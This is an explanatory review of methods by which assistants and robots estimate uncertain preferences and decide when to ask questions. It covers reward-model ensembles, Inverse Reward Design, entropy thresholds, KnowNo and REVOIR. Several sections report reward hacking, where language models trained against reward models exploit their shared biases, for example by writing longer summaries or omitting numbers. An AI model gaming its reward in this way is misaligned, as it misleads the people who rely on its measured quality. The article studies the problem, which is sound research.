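An exact reasoner would account for this in its belief. Suppose responses are worth 4 on average, with a variance of 4, and the mean score of an odd response has an error variance of 12. The best estimate for an odd response that scores 6 is then 4 + (4/16) · (6 − 4) = 4.5. This is less than the familiar response's score of 4.67, so a robot that trusts that score would now choose the familiar response. The same correction raises an odd response's score from 2 to 3.5, whereas a penalty for disagreement would lower it. Pessimism can therefore lead to the right choice among the top candidates, but it is a crude substitute for a well-calibrated belief.

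### The robot and the lava

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues had already tried cautious planning over many possible rewards, with robots instead of language models. They started from the idea that people write a reward function with particular situations in mind. A designer who tests a robot on grass and dirt may reward reaching the target and penalize grass, but never think about lava. The robot should therefore treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants.

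As in Bobu and colleagues' work, the robot scores a path by a weighted sum of its features. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote and w the weights the designer really has in mind. The robot's belief is

b(w) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the prior probability of w, φ̃ is the average feature vector of the behavior that w̃ produces in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. If there was no lava in training, every weight on lava would have led to the same behavior there, so the written reward gives the robot no evidence about the true weight on lava.

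This uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose a shortcut crosses lava that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10. The lava's expected value is 0, so a robot that maximizes expected reward takes the shortcut. Even with exact calculations, the robot would avoid the lava only if its starting belief made unfamiliar ground more likely to be harmful than useful, or if it could find out more before choosing a path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sampled possible reward weights and had the robot choose the path with the best worst-case reward across the sample.

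Their test world was a grid. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test map was 5 percent lava. The experiment had four versions:

- In the first, the robot had a sensor reading for lava, but the designer had never needed to give it a weight.
- In the second, two sets of sensors agreed throughout training but gave conflicting readings on lava, which looked like the target to one and like grass to the other.
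- In the third, the robot had only 50 raw measurements per square, and the designer fitted the reward directly to 1,000 examples of safe terrain.
- In the fourth, the designer first trained a classifier for the safe terrain types and based the reward on its output.

The cautious robot crossed lava less often than one that took the written reward literally, even when neither the designer nor the robot had any concept of lava. The classifier version was the hardest for every method. Each square went through the classifier before the robot scored it, so there was a good chance that the classifier would label at least one lava square as the target.

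The robot could find the worst-case reward weights for a whole path or separately at each step. The per-step search is more conservative, but it was also much more reliable with a limited sample, because each type of bad terrain needed only one sampled reward that treated it as bad. The whole-path search needed a single sample that assigned low reward to every bad terrain at once.

As with reward models, the sampled rewards needed a common zero point. The researchers tried setting it at the starting square, at the average behavior in training, and at a measure of the total reward available. The training average worked best, probably because the test maps usually offered a path much like those in training. If the zero point is badly chosen, a cautious robot may pick an action just because it scores 0 under every sample.

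Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot like this would also avoid a giant pot of gold if nobody had mentioned gold. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to solving this problem, but leave that to later work.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) uses the same kind of inference but plans with the average reward. It reduces the uncertainty by collecting more evidence from the designer, who writes a separate reward for each training environment. The robot then combines these rewards into one belief. Hadfield-Menell's thesis reports two studies of this approach, one with 30 people in grid worlds and one with 60 people choosing rewards for a robot arm. In both, people finished faster than when they wrote one reward for all environments, and the resulting behavior was closer to the best possible.

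### How much ensembles reduced over-optimization

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models on small language models. Instead of paying people to rate every response, they treated the scores from a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true quality. They also used that model to label the training data for much smaller reward models, most of which had 44 million parameters. In one version, they flipped a quarter of the labels, because human raters disagree about that often.

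They optimized against the small models in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. PPO, the reinforcement learning method that failed in the Minecraft game, changes the language model itself. It is usually combined with a KL penalty for moving too far from the original model.

In best-of-n sampling with n as high as 12,500, ensembles improved final quality over single reward models by about 30 percent with clean labels and about 75 percent with noisy ones. Ensembles that used the minimum score or a variance penalty showed no over-optimization, but those that used the mean score did over-optimize when the labels were noisy.

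With PPO, the two pessimistic rules reduced over-optimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which made the results much worse. With noisy labels, disagreement among the reward models grew during training to about two and a half times its starting level when the language model optimized the mean, but by only about 20 percent with a variance penalty. The language model had been moving toward responses that some reward models overrated, and the variance penalty largely stopped this.

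Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with preferences from human raters. Their reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores differed on the responses that optimization produced. When two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half of the time. Models from the same pretraining run were more likely to overrate the same responses.

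The following results are for summarizing Reddit posts using best-of-n sampling with the largest of these models. The win rate is how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to one from the original language model.

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

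The rule for combining rewards made little difference, though the mean was usually at or near the top and the minimum was generally worse. With reinforcement learning, quality as scored by the larger reward model fell in many runs that used a single reward model, but only rarely in runs that used ensembles with varied pretraining. However, the larger model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models it was used to evaluate. Evaluation with a separate language model that was not trained on this data revealed more reward hacking, so the larger model's scores probably overstated how well the ensembles worked.

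### Mistakes that every member makes

Even in the ensembles with varied pretraining, the members shared errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found that after training for helpfulness, roughly half of the responses contained lists, compared with about 8 percent in the preference data. When models were trained for summary quality, their summaries became twice as long, and the longest passage copied from the source also doubled in length. When they were trained for factual accuracy, their summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that can be wrong. In each case the ensemble members had the same bias, so averaging their scores didn't remove it.

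Eisenstein and colleagues argue that ensembles estimate uncertainty well when comparing familiar responses of similar quality but underestimate it far from the training data. For example, if slightly longer summaries tend to be better in the data, every model may learn that longer is better and apply that rule to lengths no rater saw.

Afrin and Shihab describe the problem mathematically. If J models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error in their mean score has variance

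σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

With a correlation of 0.5, the average of five models is only as reliable as the average of 1.7 independent ones, and adding more models can never raise that figure above 2. The expected disagreement among J models with correlation ρ is σ² · (1 − ρ) · (J − 1)/J. This shrinks as the correlation grows, so the ensemble looks more certain while its average becomes less reliable.

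They also prove that scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If three models each give a response a 9, it could be worth 9, or it could be worth 2 and overrated by 7 by every model. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a person's judgment or a test that checks the answer, or further assumptions about the errors.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) reaches a matching conclusion about training. As an ensemble of reward models grows, a language model trained on it approaches the one that the true reward would have produced, provided the reward models' errors average out to zero. Reward hacking persists if the reward models share a bias.

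### Ensembles and Bayesian reward models in 2026

By 2026, researchers understood these limits better, but no rule for combining scores had clearly beaten the mean. Afrin and Shihab compared six rules on 120 school math problems, with five judges choosing among 32 attempted answers to each. The mean chose a correct answer for 10 percent of the problems and the minimum for 10.8 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. The best single judge chose correctly for 7.5 percent, and a perfect judge would have done so for 37 percent. Across all the possible panels, five judges did slightly but significantly better than one, and their scores overstated the quality of the chosen answer much less. The study tested one task with a very weak language model, which solved only 3 percent of the problems per attempt, so it provides little evidence about stronger systems. In a related test, four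 judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) try to improve the reward model instead of the combining rule. They build each score from a small number of hidden factors that can't be negative, and infer a probability distribution over them. Keeping most factors at zero is meant to suppress accidental cues such as length. They report much less over-optimization than with strong alternatives, and better accuracy on unfamiliar data. Their approach addresses the cause of errors like the growing summaries, whereas a variance penalty helps only if the models disagree about them.

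A second approach measures how unusual a response is. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes responses whose internal features are far from those of the original model's responses, and needs only one reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a separate estimate of uncertainty and subtracts a multiple of it from each response's score before choosing the best of n. The researchers trained this estimate only on school math problems and tested it on harder math and general reasoning. Unlike disagreement between reward models, this kind of measure can flag a response that every model scores at 9. But it penalizes unusual responses whether they are good or bad, so it also has the pot-of-gold problem.

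*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces an action's reward both when the reward model is uncertain and when people's preferences are uncertain. The discount discourages the action in both cases, but an assistant should respond to them differently. More training data can fix a poorly trained model, but if half of Alice's family wants apple pie and the other half wants cherry, the robot needs to find out who is coming to dinner.

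### Asking, waiting and learning with an ensemble

Reward-model ensembles are mostly used before the assistant is deployed. They help train a language model or choose among several finished responses. The combined score doesn't reward the assistant for what it could learn from a user's answer to a question.

The reward models score a clarifying question like any other response. If raters liked questions of that kind, the models will score it highly, whether or not the answer could change what the assistant does next. Pessimism might even favor "Which filling would you like?" because it is a familiar sentence to which the models give similar scores. The question would seem relevant, but the assistant would be asking it because of those scores rather than because it needed the answer. Getting the assistant to postpone a question is harder still, since a score for one response doesn't compare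 asking now with asking after the crust is ready.

Keeping options open would require the reward models to score unfinished work by what it could still become. If each model predicted a crust's long-run value for one filling, both the mean and the minimum of their scores would favor the plain crust over the cinnamon one. But this would be QMDP with a separate network for each goal, and it would have the same faults. The reward models in these studies score finished responses, so they don't estimate the long-run value of unfinished work.

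The assistant could learn from Alice's behavior by updating the weight on each model in the ensemble. Suppose it gives the odd response, and Alice says she would have preferred the familiar one. The preference formula gives this choice a probability of 0.02 under the first model, 0.05 under the second and 0.95 under the third. Bayes' rule would raise the third model's weight from 1/3 to about 0.94, and the assistant would stop giving odd responses.

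The ensembles that Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues tested have no such step. Each model's input includes the conversation, so Alice's words can affect its scores, but its weight in the ensemble stays the same whatever she says. Coste and colleagues note that some developers periodically retrain their reward models on new feedback, and they leave open whether ensembles would help as much in that case. Retraining could correct an error the models share, but only after people had seen and judged some of the bad responses.

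A few projects combine uncertain rewards with questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) have the system query the designer, and the second also uses cautious planning. Hahami and colleagues mention a 2026 system that sends the cases its reward model is unsure about to a stronger language model. There is only weak evidence that reward-model disagreement is a good way to choose questions. According to Afrin and Shihab, Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that choosing comparisons for raters by disagreement did no better than choosing them at random. All of these questions go to a designer, a rater or another model, and none helps the assistant decide when to ask Alice about her pie.

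| Behavior | Reward-model ensemble with a pessimistic score |
|---|---|
| Relevant asking | Lost: the score leaves out what an answer would be worth |
| Postponed asking | Lost |
| Keeping options open | Lost: the models judge finished responses |
| Caution | Distorted: disagreement triggers it, so it misses shared mistakes and avoids good risks |
| Learning from behavior | Lost: the weight on each model never changes during use |
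| Deference | Untested |

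## Asking when uncertainty crosses a threshold

Many systems ask a person for help when their uncertainty exceeds a limit. Some measure uncertainty by the entropy of a belief, some by how far the members of an ensemble disagree, and some by the number of options they can't rule out. Deciding this way takes little computation, because the system doesn't have to plan over future beliefs or even have a reward function.

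The entropy of a belief b is

H(b) = −Σ b(g) · log₂ b(g)

Entropy is 0 if the robot is certain of the goal and log₂ n if n goals are equally likely. A robot that asks when entropy exceeds 1 bit would ask Alice about the filling, because its entropy about the filling is 1.49 bits.

### Why no single limit works

The table compares entropy with value of information for five things the robot might not know. Asking subtracts 1 point, as before.

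| What the robot doesn't know | Entropy in bits | Value of the answer | Exact robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's favorite house color, from eight equally likely ones | 3.00 | 0 | Doesn't ask |
| The filling | 1.49 | 5 | Asks |
| The filling, if a wrong pie is worth 9.5 | 1.49 | 0.25 | Doesn't ask |
| The filling, after two hints of blueberry | 0.25 | 0.35 | Doesn't ask |
| Whether Alice is allergic to nuts | 0.14 | 1.96 | Asks |

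In the last row, there is a 2 percent chance that Alice is allergic. A nut pie is worth 10 to her if she isn't and −1,000 if she is, and a nut-free pie is worth 8 either way. Without an answer, the robot should make the nut-free pie, because the nut pie's expected value is −10.2. With an answer, it can make the nut pie 98 percent of the time and the nut-free pie otherwise, for an average of 9.96. Asking is worth a point because it raises the expected value by 1.96.

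A robot with a threshold of 1 bit asks about the house color but not about the nut allergy. A threshold low enough to make it ask about the allergy also triggers all four other questions, three of which aren't worth asking. This happens because entropy doesn't account for how much a wrong guess would matter.

A partial fix is to measure uncertainty about the best action instead of about Alice. The best pie is the same whatever her favorite color is, so the entropy in the first row falls to 0. The other rows stay the same, so the robot still asks the easygoing Alice a question and ignores the allergy.

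Designers can also use practice problems to tune the threshold. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested this in a guessing game where naming the right animal was worth 1 point and the right disease 10. When each question subtracted 0.01 or 0.02 points, the best simple strategy was to keep asking until the language model's stated confidence reached 0.9. At 0.10 points the best threshold was 0.5, and at 0.20 the best simple strategy was not to ask. A well-tuned threshold sometimes did about as well as calculating the value of each question, but it needed retuning whenever the task or the penalty changed.

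Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, found that using a threshold can also make a model perform much worse. They tested CLAM, an earlier method that asks when a request looks ambiguous enough, with a threshold tuned on validation data. CLAM raised a small language model's score from 27 to 46 percent on a travel task but lowered it from 49 to 20 percent on another task, Telepathy. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, add that a threshold ignores the chance that the user will correct the assistant without being asked.

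### Choosing the question that removes the most uncertainty

Once the trigger fires, the system has to pick a question. The usual choice is the one with the highest expected information gain, which is the average drop in entropy:

IG(q) = H(b) − Σ P(y) · H(b after y)

This has the same structure as value of information, with entropy in place of expected reward. "Is it apple?" gains 1 bit, "Which filling?" gains 1.49 bits, and "What color should the house be?" gains 3 bits. A robot that could ask any of these would ask about the house first. Huang and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which an assistant must choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airlines the traveler likes may reveal more about the traveler, but only a question about the arrival deadline helps with the choice.

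Information gain is a much better guide in guessing games, where identifying the hidden item is the whole task. Much of the research on how language models ask questions uses such games. For example, *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) scores a question by how much it reduces the logarithm of the number of remaining candidates. The player in these games knows the goal from the start and has to find out a fact.

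Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, found that asking more informative questions does not always improve play much. In their version of Battleship, a captain has at most 40 shots to sink the ships hidden on an 8 × 8 board, and can ask a partner who sees the whole board up to 15 yes-or-no questions. The researchers had language models propose several questions, then picked the one with the highest expected information gain. For Llama-4-Scout, one of the weaker models, this cut the share of pointless questions from 18.5 to 0.2 percent. But its targeting score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by less than 0.03 because the model was bad at turning answers into shots. When a program also used the answers to choose the shots and decide when to ask, the score rose from 0.37 to 0.76.

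Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, applied information gain to real preferences. Their system, OPEN, learns what news a person likes to read:

1. A language model lists ten features of articles, such as whether they discuss science, and ranks them by likely importance.
2. The system samples many possible sets of weights on these features, with more variation for the features ranked higher.
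3. It considers every comparison between two kinds of article, each with two of the features, and picks the one with the highest expected information gain.
4. The language model turns this comparison into an ordinary question with two example articles.
5. The system updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each answer.

About 40 people tried each version for five minutes and then chose between 15 pairs of real articles. OPEN's predictions improved faster than those of a system in which the language model generated its own comparisons. Given the same questions and answers, the language model also predicted people's choices less accurately than the explicit weights did. These results are good evidence for keeping an explicit belief about preferences. They don't test whether OPEN asks at the right moments, because the five minutes were set aside for questions and the system had no other task.

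Choosing the most informative question can also confuse the person who has to answer it. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that has learned where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative question compares a low path that ends at the stack with a high path that never reaches it. A person who sees this will think the robot still doesn't know where the dishes go. In the paper's studies, people learned no more about what the robot had learned from such questions than from random ones. A robot that also considered what its questions revealed to people learned just as efficiently and kept them better informed.

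Two results from 2026 help show when information gain works. *CLAIM* (2026) groups several language models' answers to the user's request by meaning, then measures the entropy over those groups. By this measure, a question gains information only if the reply changes what the assistant would say, which avoids the house-color problem. But the models may also disagree because they don't know a fact, and the user can't always supply it.

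Huang and colleagues directly compared information gain and estimated value as guides to which questions an assistant should practice during training. Compared with no guidance, an approximation of information gain raised scores in four of six settings but lowered them by 2.0 and 3.3 points in the other two. They suggest that scores may have fallen because informative questions used up turns the assistant needed for the task. Guidance by estimated value gave higher average scores than information gain in all six settings.

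### Asking before the answer is needed

A robot that asks whenever its current uncertainty crosses a threshold will ask even if it won't need the answer for an hour. In Alice's kitchen, the robot is most uncertain before it starts baking, so it tries to ask immediately. If Alice is out of reach and the robot waits for her answer before doing anything, dinner is late. If she can answer her phone, the robot calls her, even though she might have mentioned the pie without being asked.

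The Battleship players showed the same pattern. Weaker models asked about 14 or 15 questions per game, nearly the full allowance, and asked them early. People and GPT-5, the strongest model tested, asked about eight and saved some for later. Grand and colleagues then gave the weaker models a one-step lookahead rule, under which the captain asks only if the chance of hitting a ship after the answer, multiplied by 0.95, is higher than the chance of hitting one now. With this rule, the models spread their questions over the game, much as people do. The rule is based on an estimate of how much an answer would improve the next shot, so it is a simple value-of-information calculation rather than a threshold on uncertainty.

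Another way to delay questions is to tie them to events. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, a separate model can trigger a question only after the assistant has used a tool and seen the result, such as a failed order lookup. Training rewards this model for questions whose answers make the user's true goal more probable. In customer-service tasks, the trained model raised the success rate from 15.4 to 17.8 percent and asked 1.3 questions per task. Before training, it asked 4.2 questions per task and slightly lowered the success rate. Waiting for a failure works for an order lookup, but it would be dangerous if the assistant needed to learn about a nut allergy.

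### KnowNo: asking when more than one option remains

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, the method with the strongest guarantee, which is designed for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. Someone might tell the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's unreliable confidence scores into a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

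It first needs a calibration set, which in these experiments was 400 example scenarios with the right action labeled:

1. For each scenario, a language model writes four possible next steps. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probabilities it gives to the five letters become the options' scores.
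3. The program subtracts the right option's score from 1. The result is large when the model gave the right option a low score.
4. It sorts these 400 numbers and picks a cutoff q̂. For a success target of 85 percent, this is the 341st smallest.
5. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 1 − q̂. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose among those that remain.

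Step 4 works because a new scenario from the same source is equally likely to have any position in the ranking, so the chance that its number is among the smallest 341 is at least 341/401, just over 85 percent. Ren and colleagues make the cutoff slightly stricter so that the target holds for 99 percent of the calibration sets they might have drawn.

Suppose q̂ is 0.75 and the model scores apple at 0.5, blueberry at 0.3 and cherry at 0.2. The robot keeps apple and blueberry and asks Alice which of the two she wants. If she wants cherry, she has to stop the robot, and this counts as one of the failures the target allows.

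For tasks with several steps, the program scores each calibration example by its worst step and uses the same cutoff at every step. The guarantee then covers the whole task rather than each step separately.

### What KnowNo achieved with robots

In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls after vague instructions such as "a few blocks" or "next to the green bowl". KnowNo came closest overall to the target success rate of 85 percent. Its main competitor, Simple Set, used the same scores without calibration. It added options, starting with the most likely, until their total score passed a limit. KnowNo needed up to 24 percent less human help for the same success rate.

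The researchers then tested physical robots. One arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, but it had been told only some of those tastes. A mobile robot in an office kitchen picked up objects and threw things away. The researchers tuned Simple Set to choose the right plan as often as KnowNo did.

| Task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
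| Sorting food (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting food | Never asking | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Office kitchen (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Office kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Office kitchen | Never asking | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its targets with fewer questions, but it still asked at least once in 92 percent of the food-sorting trials. The guarantee holds no matter how bad the language model is, because a worse model leaves more options in the set and so prompts more questions. With GPT-3.5, which was biased toward the letters D and E, the rate of questions in the kitchen task rose to 86 percent.

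### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee assumes that new scenarios come from the same source as the calibration examples, that the text describes the scene correctly, that the robot can carry out the chosen action, and that people answer faithfully. In the kitchen tests, the robot had the right plan 87 percent of the time but completed only 76 percent of the tasks, which shows how much its ability to carry out actions matters.

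The guarantee is also an average over scenarios, and it counts every failure equally. A robot that always bakes the nut pie is right 98 percent of the time, so it meets a target of 85 or even 95 percent without asking any questions, although its expected reward is −10.2. A target of 99 percent would force the robot to deal with the allergy, but would also make it ask more about harmless choices.

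KnowNo handles timing better than a threshold on the belief, because its options are next steps rather than goals. Every pie starts with the same crust, so at first there should be only one option and no reason to ask. Once the crust is ready, the options differ and the robot asks about the filling. If cherry pie needed its own crust, the options would differ earlier and the robot would ask earlier. But the robot doesn't look further ahead than the next step. If Alice is about to board a plane, it makes the crust without asking, and by the time the crust is ready it is too late to ask her.

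### Sending people the comparisons that models disagree about

Systems that learn a reward model also have to choose which questions to ask, usually about which of two behaviors a person prefers. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players this way. People compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, and three reward models learned from their choices. The program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and showed people the ones for which the three models' predictions differed most.

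Christiano and colleagues then repeated the training with randomly chosen pairs and with answers from a program instead of people. In some tasks, choosing pairs by disagreement gave worse results than choosing them at random. They called disagreement a crude approximation and wrote that pairs would ideally be chosen by the value of the information gained. Similarly, Gleave and Irving later found that choosing by disagreement did no better than choosing at random.

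One weakness is that disagreement can come from noise. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) measures disagreement as p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that favor the first clip. Suppose three models put the probability that a person prefers the first clip at 0.51, 0.51 and 0.49. Two of the three favor the first clip, so the disagreement is 2/9. It is also 2/9 if the probabilities are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05. In that second case, the person's choice would provide an expected 0.65 bits of information about which model is right, compared with only about 0.0003 bits in the first case, where all three models predict close to a coin flip.

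Information gain, which the same paper tests as an alternative, can distinguish these cases. But it can still assign value to a comparison between two behaviors that the finished system would never choose. In the 2017 experiments, disagreement also determined only which comparisons people saw, not whether to ask, because the number of comparisons followed a schedule.

### Robots that call their teacher

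Thresholds are also common in interactive imitation learning, where a robot practices a task and a human teacher shows it what to do. The original method, DAgger, requires continuous input from the teacher. Later versions let the robot act alone and call the teacher only when a warning signal crosses a threshold. *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanović and colleagues, 2025) lists many such signals from earlier work, including disagreement within an ensemble, unfamiliar camera images and a low estimate of future reward, which at least takes some account of the stakes.

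In their own system, the robot shows the teacher its plan when it is unsure. The teacher can approve the plan, say that it would be right for a different instruction, or demonstrate something better. The program uses the answers to estimate how often the robot is wrong at each level of uncertainty, then adjusts the threshold for asking to meet a target set by the user, such as a minimum success rate or the share of failures that the robot should catch by asking. The robot also occasionally asks at random, since otherwise it would get no feedback on plans it was wrongly confident about.

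This removes the need to choose a limit by hand, but like KnowNo it treats all failures as equally bad. The robot also calls the teacher because it is unsure how to carry out an instruction it already has, not because it is unsure what the person wants. A robot that could bake any pie perfectly might never call, even if it had no idea which one Alice wanted.

### Verdicts for the threshold and for KnowNo

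A threshold can also fail when Alice objects. If her "stop" lowers the robot's belief in apple from 99 to about 85 percent, the entropy of its beliefs rises to only about 0.8 bits. A robot that asks only above 1 bit therefore continues with the apples, whereas the exact robot would stop and ask.

The first column below is for a robot that updates its belief by Bayes' rule and acts on the most likely goal once the belief's entropy is below the limit.

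| Behavior | Threshold on the entropy of the belief | KnowNo |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant asking | Distorted: ignores the stakes | Distorted: asks about the next step, but ignores the stakes |
| Postponed asking | Lost: asks as soon as it is unsure | Distorted: waits for the step that needs the answer, even if Alice is leaving |
| Keeping options open | Lost: settles on a goal, then acts on it | Untested |
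| Caution | Lost when the danger is unlikely | Lost when the danger is unlikely |
| Learning from behavior | Kept | Untested |
| Deference | Distorted: responds only if the objection leaves it unsure enough or changes the likeliest goal | Untested, except that a person can stop it when no option fits |

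## Estimating what an answer would be worth

A threshold on uncertainty doesn't account for how bad a wrong guess would be. The direct remedy is to calculate the value of the answer, as the exact robot does. In Alice's kitchen, this calculation uses three goals, three answers and a table of rewards, but a request in ordinary language doesn't come with these. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use a language model to supply the goals, answers and rewards. Their method, REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), requires no training and does its calculations during the conversation.

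### How REVOIR chooses between asking and acting

In the question-answering experiment, each turn goes as follows:

1. A language model reads the conversation and writes up to five guesses about what the user means.
2. It scores each guess from 0 to 10 for how well it fits everything the user has said. Dividing each score by the total gives the guess's weight.
3. It drafts an answer and scores it against each guess. The weighted average is the expected reward of answering now.
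4. It proposes five questions. For each question and each guess, it plays a user who meant that and writes the reply.
5. After each imagined reply, it recalculates the weights, drafts a new answer and scores it.
6. The program averages these results for each question, subtracts the costs, and compares the best question with answering now.

In symbols, the assistant asks question q if

Σ P(y) · [V_act(b after y) − C(y)] − C(q) > V_act(b)

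where V_act is the expected reward of acting, C(q) is the user's cost of reading the question, and C(y) is the cost of writing reply y. In this experiment a message is free up to a word budget. Beyond that the cost rises steadily and reaches 1 at twice the budget. A short question with a short reply therefore costs nothing, whereas every question to Alice subtracts 1.

Suppose the model scores apple at 10, blueberry at 6 and cherry at 4. The weights are then 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, as before. Alice names her pie in the imagined replies, so asking is worth 9 and baking now is worth 5. The robot therefore asks. Like the exact robot, it doesn't ask about the color of the house, or about the filling if Alice is easygoing.

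The nut allergy is harder to handle because a weight of 2 percent requires a score of about 0.2 when "no allergy" scores 10, and the prompt's examples are numbers like 3, 7 and 8.5. If the model rounds up to 1, the allergy gets 9 percent and the robot still asks. If it rounds down to 0, or leaves the allergy out of its five guesses, the robot bakes the nut pie. The calculation accounts for the stakes only for possibilities on the list. But the model can revise the list every turn, so it can add rhubarb if Alice rejects all three pies.

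### The test on ambiguous questions

"Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th Street?" has different answers for the 1947 film and the 1994 remake. CondAmbigQA, the dataset for the first experiment, contains 2,000 such questions with a reference answer for each meaning. GPT-4o-mini simulated a user who had one meaning in mind, and the assistant could ask up to ten clarifying questions before answering. GPT-4o-mini also graded the final answers from 0 to 1. The test set had 380 question-meaning pairs.

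Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran the main comparison with Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini. Two of the alternatives used a list of weighted guesses, as REVOIR does. One asked questions until the entropy of its guesses fell below a tuned limit, and the other replaced the reward with information gain but kept the penalty for sending messages. Another alternative, ReAct, is a common way of prompting a model to write down a thought before each action. With GPT-5.4-mini, the entropy and information-gain versions came close to REVOIR in correctness, with a slight edge for information gain, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. REVOIR gave more correct answers than any version of ReAct.

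The most detailed figures are for a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. A larger word budget reduces the penalty for long messages, so REVOIR and the information-gain version ask more questions.

| Method | Questions | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Information gain, smallest word budget | 2.0 | 0.526 |
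| Information gain, largest word budget | 9.1 | 0.536 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| ReAct, voting and choosing among 20 samples | 5.6 | 0.564 |
| Model that already has the right answer | 0 | 0.619 |

REVOIR beat information gain at every word budget, which supports valuing answers by their effect on the reward. Its advantage over ordinary prompting is much less clear with this model. At about four questions, REVOIR scored 0.544 and ReAct scored 0.541, but REVOIR used more than six times as many tokens. Sampling ReAct 20 times gave the best score but used over three times as many tokens as REVOIR's largest setting. If each question subtracts more than 0.008 from the score, REVOIR with a suitable budget scores higher than all the alternatives.

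When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered directly, without asking questions, and used more than minimal reasoning, it outscored every interactive method because it covered several meanings of the question. For the Santa question, it listed actors from five versions of the story. The grading did not penalize length. Covering several meanings is a sensible way to answer a factual question, but a robot with only one pie crust has to choose which pie to bake.

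### Asking first or being corrected afterwards

Sometimes the least disruptive way to find out what a person wants is to start and see whether they object. Suppose Alice is in the kitchen, and the robot can set out the apples before it uses them. If she wants another filling, she will say so, which subtracts 1, as answering a question would. She says nothing half the time, so the pie is worth 10 half the time and 9 otherwise. Setting out the apples is therefore worth 9.5 on average, compared with 9 for asking.

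If the robot has to peel and slice the apples before Alice notices, a correction might subtract 3. Starting is then worth 8.5, less than the 9 for asking, so the robot should ask. When starting and asking both lead to the right pie, starting is better if the chance of being wrong, multiplied by the amount a correction subtracts, is less than the amount a question subtracts. Once the pie is in the oven, no correction can help, so starting is again worth 5 and asking 9.

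REVOIR includes this in its value of acting, by adding what it expects to earn after a correction. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested it by letting the simulated user reject an answer and explain what they had meant, up to five times. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B, with the largest word budget where one applies:

| Method | Questions, if the first answer is final | Questions, if the user can correct | Corrections | Questions plus corrections |
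|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.6 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Information gain | 9.1 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 10.2 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 11.9 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 5.1 |

When the user could correct it, REVOIR asked less at all seven word budgets and made fewer total interruptions at all but the smallest, with no loss of correctness. Every other method needed more interruptions in total, including ReAct, even though its prompt included a note that it could commit to an answer sooner and learn from the user's reaction.

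Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception. When it expected corrections, it almost stopped asking questions under every method except information gain. It asked few questions overall, so this may have more to do with a general tendency not to ask than with a judgment about whether asking was worthwhile.

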